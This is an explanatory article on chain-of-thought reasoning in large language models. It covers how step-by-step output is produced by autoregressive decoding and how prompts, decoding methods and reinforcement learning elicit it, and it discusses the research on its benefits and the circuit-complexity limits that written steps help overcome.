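# Chain-of-thought reasoning in large language models: how it is elicited, whether it is faithful, and how far it is a chain of probabilistic steps

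## How a language model writes out its reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it can answer straight away or write out intermediate steps first. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined it as a series of steps in natural language that lead to the final output. They obtained such steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" that write long chains without needing examples in the prompt.

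That paper's opening illustration is a word problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. When the prompt included an example question with only its answer, the model answered 27, which is wrong. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that using 20 of the 23 apples left 23 − 20 = 3, that buying 6 more made 3 + 6 = 9, and that the answer was 9. A few extra lines of text can matter this much because of how the network produces text.

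### Tokens, layers and the loop

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text. Many tokens are whole words, and others are parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Splitting text this way can make arithmetic awkward. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the example of a vocabulary in which 123 is one token but 124 is two.

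To continue a text, the network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to each vector, weighting some positions more than others, and a second operation then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position can reflect all of the preceding text. The network uses that vector to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. One run from text to probabilities is called a forward pass.

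Each model has a fixed number of layers. Current models have from 12 to more than 100, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126, as Barolo reports. In the standard design, the model uses the same number of layers to produce every token, whether it is the obvious end of a stock phrase or the answer to a hard sum. The model cannot complete a calculation in one pass if it needs more successive operations than the layers can perform.

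A forward pass yields only probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, uses them to pick one token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. The loop stops when the decoder picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. This process is called autoregressive generation, because each output becomes part of the next input. Krishnamurthy points out that the user's prompt has no special status once the loop is running. A "3" that the model wrote enters the next forward pass in the same way as a "3" in the question. In the apple problem, the text already contains "23 − 20 = 3" when the second step begins, and the only sum left is 3 + 6.

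Software usually stores some of the internal vectors from earlier positions so that the network does not have to recompute them for every new token. This cache adds no information beyond the text, since the network could rebuild it from the same tokens.

### The probability of a chain

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. The chance that a card drawn from a full deck is a king is 4 in 52, but given that the card is a jack, queen or king, it is 4 in 12. All the probabilities from a forward pass are conditional, because each is the probability that a particular token comes next given the text so far.

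Multiplying them gives the probability of a longer text. If $Q$ is the question and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens that follow it, then

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid Q)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(t_k \mid Q,\,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}).$$

Every factor has the entire preceding text behind the bar, including whatever the decoder has already picked. The tokens fall naturally into steps, usually sentences or lines of working. With $S_1,\dots,S_m$ for the steps and $A$ for the answer, the same product becomes

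$$P(S_1,\dots,S_m,A \mid Q)=\left[\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(S_i \mid Q,\,S_1,\dots,S_{i-1})\right]P(A \mid Q,\,S_1,\dots,S_m).$$

*Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a product of this form, with "thoughts" in place of steps. If the model answers directly, the product reduces to $P(A \mid Q)$.

The chain rule of probability lets the probability of any sequence, even a month of weather, be split up like this, so these formulas are not evidence about how a model reasons. For tokens, the product also describes how the model generates text, because the network computes a probability for each possible next token and the decoder draws from that distribution. The distribution over steps exists only as a consequence of many such draws, and no part of the system computes a list of possible next sentences with their probabilities. Such a list would be impractically long. Hydari and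 Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5\times10^{93}$ different sequences of only 20 tokens.

Researchers who study chains of thought often use the term "latent variable" from probability theory, which means a quantity that belongs to a probability model but that nobody observes directly, like the illness behind a set of recorded symptoms. Dohan and colleagues treat the chain of thought as a latent variable because a collection of questions and answers does not contain the reasoning that links them, even though anyone can read a chain once a model has written it. An answer's total probability therefore has to include the probability of reaching it through every possible chain.

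A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. In snakes and ladders, for example, a counter's next square depends only on its current square and the next roll of the dice. Blackjack is different, because the cards already dealt change the odds on the next one. Simple language models often let each token depend only on the last few, a shortcut that *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) traces to Markov's work of 1913. A modern model conditions on far more, typically around 100,000 tokens by Krishnamurthy's estimate. Even so, the steps in a chain of thought may behave roughly like a Markov chain, with each depending on little beyond the one before.

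### One fork in the apple problem

Suppose the model has written that the cafeteria used 20 apples for lunch, "so they had 23", and the forward pass for the next token gives a minus sign probability 0.8 and a plus sign probability 0.2. These probabilities and the numbers that follow are invented.

If the decoder draws the minus sign, the line continues "23 − 20 = 3". If it draws the plus sign, the likely continuation is "23 + 20 = 43", and the next step will add 6 to 43. The later forward passes run on the text as it stands. To keep the arithmetic short, let the rest of the line follow with certainty after either sign, let the second step add its numbers correctly with probability 0.95, and let the final answer repeat the result of that step with probability 0.99. The correct chain then has probability

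$$0.8\times0.95\times0.99\approx0.75,$$

and the chain that ends in 49 has probability

$$0.2\times0.95\times0.99\approx0.19.$$

Other errors share the remaining probability of 0.06. Over a hundred runs with the same network and the same question, about 75 would follow the correct chain and answer 9, and about 19 would answer 49. In most of the failures, the addition is correct and the error is in a single earlier token. Real models sometimes go back and correct such a token, which this toy calculation ignores. When a model answers directly, it writes no intermediate steps where the chain could branch like this, so any subtraction and addition must happen inside its layers.

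Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. Before applying the softmax, the software divides each score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$:

$$p_T(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T=1$, the probabilities are the ones the network learned in training. With only two candidates, dividing the scores by $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$, so the minus sign's original odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{1/T}$ to 1.

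| Temperature | Odds on the minus sign | Minus | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The scores are the same in every row. As the temperature falls towards zero, the minus sign's probability approaches one. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting most software always picks the most likely token, which practitioners call greedy decoding. Here it would produce the correct sign, minus, on every run. If the network had given the plus sign a probability of 0.55, greedy decoding would have produced the wrong sign on every run, while sampling at $T=1$ would still have produced the minus sign in about 45 runs out of 100.

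### Where chance enters

The draw is the only random step. In a typical implementation, the computer generates a number between 0 and 1. In the apple example, a number below 0.8 selects the minus sign, and any other number selects the plus sign. Even this number comes from a deterministic algorithm, so a run with the same starting seed will reproduce the same text if all other conditions are identical.

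The forward pass contains no random draw. With the weights and numerical conditions held constant, its multiplications, additions and similar operations always give the same scores for the same text. Hydari and Iqbal warn against picturing the network as trying out random lines of reasoning inside a pass. They extend the warning to reasoning models, whose chains are token sequences like any other and can vary from run to run simply because there are more tokens to sample. Some systems use extra software around the network to generate several chains and choose among them.

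Between one token and the next, the network may carry out several operations that build on each other, none of which is random. The randomness comes in when the decoder picks the next token, and this matters for any account of reasoning as a series of random steps.

In practice, commercial services often give varying outputs even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a large open model from the Qwen family was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The variation came from rounding errors, which change slightly with the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. That order depends on how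 many users' requests the server is handling together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the change in rounding can be enough to swap them. Once the company's engineers had made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

The variation therefore came from the serving system, not from randomness in the network. *Beyond Reproducibility*, a 2026 study of token probabilities, found that numerical variation has little effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the chain could continue in different ways.

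### Three questions

This mechanism leaves three larger questions open. One is how prompts, decoding methods and training get a model to write useful steps, when the same network may otherwise go straight to a wrong answer.

Another question is whether the written steps reflect the computation that produces the answer. The loop makes the steps available to later forward passes, but the answer may not depend on them, because the question is also still in the text and the layers may get from it to the answer by another route. Wei and colleagues hoped that a chain would give insight into a model's behaviour, but conceded that fully explaining the computations behind an answer was still an open question.

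The last question is whether a chain of interacting random steps is the best description of multi-step reasoning in these models. It correctly describes how the models generate tokens, but the product formula would hold for any text. Whether it also explains the reasoning depends on how errors spread along a chain, how much the outcome depends on single steps, and how much of the computation the network does without writing anything down.

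## How step-by-step reasoning is elicited

There are three ways to get a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers: changing the prompt, changing how the decoder picks tokens, and training the model until it writes long chains of reasoning by default. The experiments on prompts came first and include the most direct tests of what makes a model write out the steps.

### Scratchpads

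A fixed number of layers limits how much a model can compute in a single forward pass. To work around this without changing the architecture, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering. For 29 + 57, the training text recorded that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with nothing to carry, and that the sum is 86. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits, then tested them on nine and ten digits. Models trained only on sums and answers failed completely on the longer numbers, while those that wrote out the carrying improved steadily with model size.

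Using a scratchpad, where the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, also helped models evaluate polynomials. With four examples in its prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) evaluated 8.8% of new polynomials correctly when it answered directly and 20.1% when it used a scratchpad. In a smaller model trained further on the task, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%.

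Using a scratchpad at first made a model worse at predicting the output of real Python programs. The model wrote a trace, which listed each line as it ran and the values of the variables after it. When trained on only 374 programming tasks, it got 5.1% of the test tasks right, half the score of a model that answered directly. When the training set also included 17,000 programs that the model itself had written, the trace-writing model reached 17.3%, while the direct one fell to 5.1%. A model apparently needs practice with an unfamiliar format before the format helps.

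The scratchpad models might have been better at addition only because their training text contained more information. To check this, Nye and colleagues took a model trained with scratchpads and retrained it to answer directly. The earlier training gave no significant benefit, so the improvement seems to depend on having the steps in the text when the model answers.

### Worked examples in the prompt

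The following year, Wei and colleagues got similar behaviour through the prompt alone, without updating the network's weights. For most of their arithmetic tests, the prompt held eight questions with manually written solutions, followed by the new question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. In the solution, the cans hold 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. Because next-token probabilities depend on the text in the prompt, these examples make a worked solution the likely continuation.

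On GSM8K, a benchmark of multi-step school math word problems, Google's PaLM model with 540 billion parameters scored 17.9% when the examples in its prompt gave only the answers and 56.9% when they also showed the working. The largest GPT-3 model rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. Worked examples did not raise scores on problems that needed only one operation, where scores were already high. PaLM scored 94.1% with either kind of example, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8%.

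Chain-of-thought prompting often made small models worse. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM dropped from 4.9% to 4.1% on GSM8K, and a GPT model of 6.7 billion parameters dropped from 4.0% to 2.4%. Wei and colleagues read the small models' chains and found them fluent but illogical. They concluded that the method helps only at around 100 billion parameters, although in their results the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score, from 9.6% to 29.9%. Much smaller models have since benefited too. In *ThoughtProbe*, Wang and Xu (2025) report that an instruction to think step by step raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 11.9% to 26.2% on GSM8K, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model from 6.4% to 16.9%. The benefit probably depends on what a model has learned, which depends on its training text as well as its size.

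Worked examples could help for reasons other than step-by-step reasoning. They make the model produce more tokens, and so do more computation, before it answers, and they might also just call up relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested these explanations on Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model by altering the examples. One version replaced the working with a row of dots, and another put the working after the answer. On GSM8K they also tried a version that gave only the equation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on two toy tasks: joining the last letters of the words in a name, and saying whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or have not flipped it.

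| What the examples contain | GSM8K | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Working, then answer | 14.3 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | not run | not run |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then working | 6.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

Only writing out the reasoning before the answer made a large difference. Equations alone helped on easier word problems, where the model could take the equation directly from the question. The result with dots is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had not been trained to use them and might have done better if it had.

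The wording of the examples also mattered. Three of the researchers each wrote solutions for the coin task, and the model's accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on whose solutions it was shown. In another trial, two researchers could not write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote examples that let it do so perfectly.

### One sentence instead of examples

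In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples and put "Let's think step by step" after the question. Their method runs the model twice. The model first writes a chain of reasoning, then receives the question and that chain, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and gives the number.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with eight worked examples did better still, at 93.0% and 48.7%, but someone had to write the examples.

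Kojima and colleagues measured accuracy on MultiArith with sixteen different phrases. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as no phrase, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. "First," gave 77.3%, almost as much as the full sentence "Let's think step by step." Worked solutions often begin with "First," even though it isn't an instruction, so its success suggests that these phrases work largely by making step-by-step text the natural continuation.

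The sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions. On the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, it fell from 54.3% to 52.3% when the researchers used the plain words "The answer is" to extract the answer. With different wording, it rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but only because that wording had lowered the score without steps. In arithmetic, the model sometimes reached the right answer, then kept writing unnecessary steps and ended on a wrong one.

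### What the examples have to contain

If a single sentence can elicit step-by-step reasoning, worked examples may not be teaching the model how to reason. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* by writing examples with bad reasoning. In one problem, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42 and they ate 35, and the task is to find how many are left. A correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The spoiled solution calculates that the sister had 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 10 and 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same answer.

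When the examples in the prompt contained invalid reasoning, the model scored 39.5% on GSM8K, compared with 48.5% with valid examples and 15.4% with examples that gave only answers. Invalid examples thus provided roughly three quarters of the benefit of valid ones. The model did not copy the bad reasoning, and when its final answer was right, its steps were almost always sound.

The model did copy other features of the examples. In another version, the solution to the chocolate question was about Patricia's hair and used different numbers. Accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than with no working. The researchers read 20 of the resulting chains and found that 15 were also off-topic, many of them about stock subjects such as cats and dogs or bus passengers. Accuracy was 23.1% when the steps in the examples were relevant but out of order.

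Critics objected that such findings came from a few fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks chosen because earlier models had done worse on them than the average human rater. On average, prompts with invalid examples scored a little below prompts with valid ones and above prompts whose examples gave only answers, but results varied greatly between tasks. The researchers also found mistakes in three sets of supposedly valid examples from earlier work. In one, −41 became −61 halfway through a multiplication, but the solution still gave the correct product of −41 and −3.

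These experiments used only one model, OpenAI's Codex, and the invalid examples were partly correct. All of them ended in correct answers, and the one that Schaeffer and colleagues print also contains a correct reminder about the order of logical operations. Beyond their layout, the examples still showed the model that it should start from the facts in the question, proceed in a sensible order and finish with an answer.

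Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn most of the skill in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that the examples mainly show what kind of output to produce. They also cite as evidence Flan-PaLM, a model already trained on chains of thought for this sort of task. Its accuracy hardly changed whichever way they corrupted the examples.

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) develop a similar idea mathematically in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*. They treat every training document as the product of a hidden task, such as writing a biography, and a prompt as evidence about which task the user has in mind. In their theory, ordinary question-and-answer examples reduce the ambiguity about the task, while worked examples also lead the model to split a hard problem into smaller tasks that it mastered in pretraining. The theory assumes a simplified picture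 of how documents are produced, so it shows how examples could have these effects but not that they do in a real model.

Bad reasoning may do more harm when a prompt contains many examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with prompts of up to 128 worked examples. The researchers used the solutions that came with their datasets because incorrect or poor model-generated solutions could lower accuracy. The studies with invalid examples used only a handful, so they don't show how far a model would follow a hundred bad solutions.

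### Chains that appear without a prompt

A model may give a worked solution a fair probability even when nothing in the prompt suggests one, but greedy decoding can hide this. If the most likely first token after a question is a number, the decoder picks it and the output begins with a direct answer. The method in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) instead takes several of the most probable first tokens, perhaps ten, and continues each one greedily. In the apple problem, a text that starts with "27" might stop there, while one that starts with "The" might go on to say that the cafeteria used 20 of its 23 apples.

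This produces several texts, and the method has to choose one. Wang and Zhou found that the model tends to be more confident in an answer when a chain precedes it. They measure confidence by comparing the two most probable tokens at each position in the answer. If $A$ is the set of those positions, and $p_1(t)$ and $p_2(t)$ are the two highest probabilities at position $t$, the score is the average gap:

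$$\Delta=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\bigl[p_1(t)-p_2(t)\bigr].$$

If a one-token answer has probability 0.90 and the next most likely token has 0.05, the score is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. If the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.35, the score is 0.05. The method works best when the answer is short and definite, and it takes more computation because the model has to write many continuations.

Wang and Xu compared it with other approaches, including the instruction to think step by step, on three small models. These are their GSM8K scores, in per cent:

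| Model | Greedy decoding | "Let's think step by step" | Alternative first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11.9 | 26.2 | 25.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.4 | 16.9 | 14.3 |
| Phi-1.5 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 23.1 |

Changing the decoder helped Mistral and Gemma nearly as much as adding the sentence did, and it helped Phi-1.5 far more. Phi-1.5's advantage did not carry over to MultiArith, where it scored 83.9% with the sentence and 25.0% with alternative first tokens.

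Wang and Xu's own method also branches at later points. A small classifier uses the network's internal vectors to keep the branches that look most like step-by-step reasoning, and the system then adds up the scores of all branches that reach the same answer. This brought Mistral to 38.2% on GSM8K without changing its weights. The model could already produce the better solutions, and the search made finding and selecting them more likely.

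### Training on checkable answers

Developers can also change a model's weights so that it writes useful steps without a special prompt or decoder. The simplest way is to train it on written solutions. Human-written solutions are slow and expensive to produce, so developers often have a model write many solutions, discard those with a wrong final answer, and train it on the rest. STaR was an early method of this kind. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs, can also use the solutions with wrong answers. Nye and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for teaching models to use scratchpads, with larger rewards for correct answers that took fewer tokens.

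In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that the company saw its first convincing results from such training in mid-2023. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 but did not disclose the details of the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1, along with a report that described the training. The clearest case in the report is R1-Zero, a sister model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions.

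In each training cycle, the model receives a question with a known answer, such as a competition math problem, and an instruction to write its reasoning before its answer. It then samples several chains of reasoning for that question, only some of which may reach the correct answer.

Next, a program gives each chain a reward. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. R1-Zero also received a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. No one graded the steps, so a chain that reached the right answer by a bad argument received the same reward as one that reached it by a good argument.

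The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then compares each chain with the rest of its group. If the $G$ chains have rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of chain $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose that two chains out of eight are correct and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct chain has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

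Finally, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make tokens in chains with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in chains with a negative advantage less probable. It limits how far a single round can move these probabilities. In the apple problem, a minus sign in the right place would become more likely, but so would the surrounding words that don't affect the answer. Over many samples, those words appear in both good and bad chains, so the changes to their probabilities tend to cancel out.

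If all eight chains are right or all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the comparison favors none of them. The model therefore learns about correctness only from questions it gets right in some chains and wrong in others.

During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to above 70% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. The model also began to stop partway through, recheck an earlier step and try another approach. DeepSeek described this rechecking as having emerged by itself.

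*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), by Liu, Chen and colleagues, later questioned part of that account. They found that the pretrained model already wrote some self-checking passages before any reinforcement learning. They also traced some of the growth in length to the algorithm, which divided each chain's contribution by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 was penalized much less per token if it had 1,000 tokens than if it had 100. Growth in length alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to reason more deeply.

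R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek trained R1 first on several thousand readable chains, then with reinforcement learning, and then with further rounds of both.

### Does training create reasoning or draw it out?

Reinforcement learning needs some successful chains to reward, which raises the possibility that it only makes a model do more often what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled chains gives the right answer. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

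$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

The trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had many attempts, often dozens or hundreds.

An invented example with two problems shows how training can make a model more reliable on a single attempt while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the base model solves the first problem in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

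Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied sharpened existing abilities without adding new ones. They found that the base models gave a high probability to the trained models' chains. By contrast, training a smaller model on chains from a stronger one could extend the range of problems it solved.

One reply is that a model making hundreds of attempts may hit the right answer through faulty reasoning, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues had checked some chains by hand and found valid solutions among them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts.

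Other researchers suspected that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The largest gains came where the base model had been weakest. This is direct evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can never add new abilities, though it does not show that shorter or narrower training usually does.

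Part of the dispute is about words. The softmax gives every token some probability, so a decoder that samples from the whole distribution can in principle produce any chain. But a proof that the base model would write once in a trillion attempts is not within its reach in any useful sense. The claim that training "draws out" an ability is therefore meaningful only if it specifies a number of attempts, and the results of studies that stop at a few hundred attempts can conflict with those of studies that train longer without either being wrong.

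The experiments with prompts and decoding methods give good reason to think that much of the ability to solve school word problems is already present in the pretrained model, because they bring it out without changing any weights. Pachocki likewise describes OpenAI's reasoning training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". That description explains less about problems that a base model practically never solves. A model may be able to perform each step and still have to learn how to choose among steps over thousands of tokens.

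### Where it helps now

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets to find which tasks benefit from step-by-step reasoning. In the published results, prompting for steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

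Early results on commonsense questions were mixed. Kojima and colleagues saw no gain, and worked examples barely helped the largest PaLM model on CommonsenseQA. But Wei and colleagues found that worked examples raised the same model's score from 68.6% to 77.8% on StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, and from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether sentences about sport were plausible. Wei and colleagues suggested that the method helps most on hard problems with several steps. A question that mostly requires recalling a fact needs little intermediate reasoning.

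Asking for steps has also become less useful because many models now write them unasked. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a 2025 Wharton School report by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, tested such requests on graduate-level science questions. Models without special reasoning training generally became a little more accurate on average, but they also missed some questions that they otherwise got right. Reasoning models gained little or nothing and took longer to answer.

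The steps themselves still helped, however. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, lets users choose how much effort it puts into reasoning. Moving from the low to the high setting typically raised accuracy by 10 to 30% on contest mathematics, advanced science questions and programming problems. But reasoning models of that period cost between 10 and 74 times as much to run on AIME as other models.

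The advantage of written reasoning over direct answers may also be shrinking because models are getting better at answering directly. Pachocki reports that better pretraining has made OpenAI's recent models much smarter even when they write no reasoning, though the essay gives no figures. PaLM gained nothing from written steps on single-operation problems because it could already solve them directly. As models improve, they may be able to directly solve more problems that once took several written steps, and written reasoning would then help mainly on harder ones.

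## What written steps add to a network of fixed depth

Some problems probably require written steps however well a model is pretrained, because one forward pass can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence. Since 2023, theorists have worked out roughly what that limit is and how far a model can exceed it by writing tokens and reading them back.

### Serial depth

Each layer updates the vectors at all positions at once, using only the output of the layer below. A longer text therefore lets the network do more computation in parallel, but it adds no layers.

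When the decoder appends a token, a result from the top layer becomes an input to the bottom layer of the next pass. If a 32-layer model writes 100 tokens, a calculation can run through as many as 3,200 layers. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this the network's effective depth, which grows in proportion to the length of the chain. Only the chosen token gets from the top layer back to the bottom, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it carries at most about 17 bits per pass.

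### What one pass can compute

Theorists prove limits on what the network can compute by comparing it to a Boolean circuit, a set of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit without loops. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. They sort problems into classes by how much the depth, memory or time needed to solve them grows as the input gets longer.

| Class | Problems it contains |
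|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Those that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR take any number of inputs |
| TC⁰ | Those that such circuits can solve when they also have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 |
| NC¹ | Those that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs, if the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length |
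| L | Those that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length |
| P | Those that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length |

In the three circuit classes, the number of gates also can't grow faster than a fixed power of the input length. Each class contains the ones above it. AC⁰ is provably smaller than TC⁰, but the other differences are conjectures. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) lists even whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question.

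Their survey also lists the limits on transformers that answer directly. A network with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in AC⁰ if it stores each number in a constant number of bits. If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the text length, which is enough to represent positions and counts, the limit is TC⁰. These limits hold for every setting of the weights, so training cannot remove them.

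TC⁰ includes multiplying long numbers and finding the median of a list. Feng and colleagues proved that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, it excludes two school exercises, evaluating arithmetic expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations, both in a simplified arithmetic with finitely many numbers. Under the same assumption, for any fixed number of layers, there is some problem size at which no choice of weights gives the right answer every time, even if the vectors grow polynomially with the input. These problems are difficult because the network can do too little of the calculation in parallel, even though the total amount is modest.

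### Shuffling five objects

Permutations, or rearrangements, illustrate the difficulty. Five objects stand in a row, the input is a list of instructions for rearranging them, and the task is to give the final order. The instruction 23145 moves the object in second place to first place, the one in third place to second, and the one in first place to third. The last two stay where they are. There are 120 possible instructions and 120 possible orders.

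| Instruction | Order after it |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 23145 | B C A D E |
| 12453 | B C D E A |
| 52341 | A C D E B |
| 13245 | A D C E B |

If the model writes the order after each instruction, every new line depends only on the line above it and one instruction. A lookup table for 120 possible orders and 120 possible instructions would need 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed how a transformer could do this for any task of this kind. The transformer counts the lines it has written, uses attention to fetch the instruction with the matching number, and finds the new state in the feedforward step that follows attention. The same few layers would work for a thousand instructions.

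Without the written lines, the network has to get from the instructions to the final order in one pass. It can merge neighbouring instructions first instead of applying them one at a time. The first two instructions above combine into 23451 and the last two into 53241, and applying these one after the other also gives A D C E B. Each round of merging halves the list, so 1,000 instructions take 10 rounds. But longer lists need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers.

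If every instruction rotated the row by some number of places, the network could add up the rotations, which is a TC⁰ problem. Adding is not enough in general, because the order of the instructions matters. For example, 23145 followed by 13245 gives B A C D E, while the reverse order gives C B A D E. In 1986 David Barrington proved that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a network of fixed depth could do this for sequences of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same. With four objects or fewer, circuits of constant depth are enough.

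Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* by training small transformers on the five-object problem. Only the models that wrote out the running result solved it well. Most of the others scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Extra information in the training data could have explained the difference, so the researchers also trained models to predict each running result without feeding it back into the text. Those models failed too.

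The limit applies to sufficiently long lists, and a deep network can handle quite long ones. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$ layers are enough for a list of $n$ instructions. By that formula, 29 layers are enough for 64 instructions and 77 for about 260,000. When they trained networks on a version with 60 of the permutations, handling a list twice as long took about 4.8 more layers. Doubling the width of a six-layer network let it handle only about seven more instructions.

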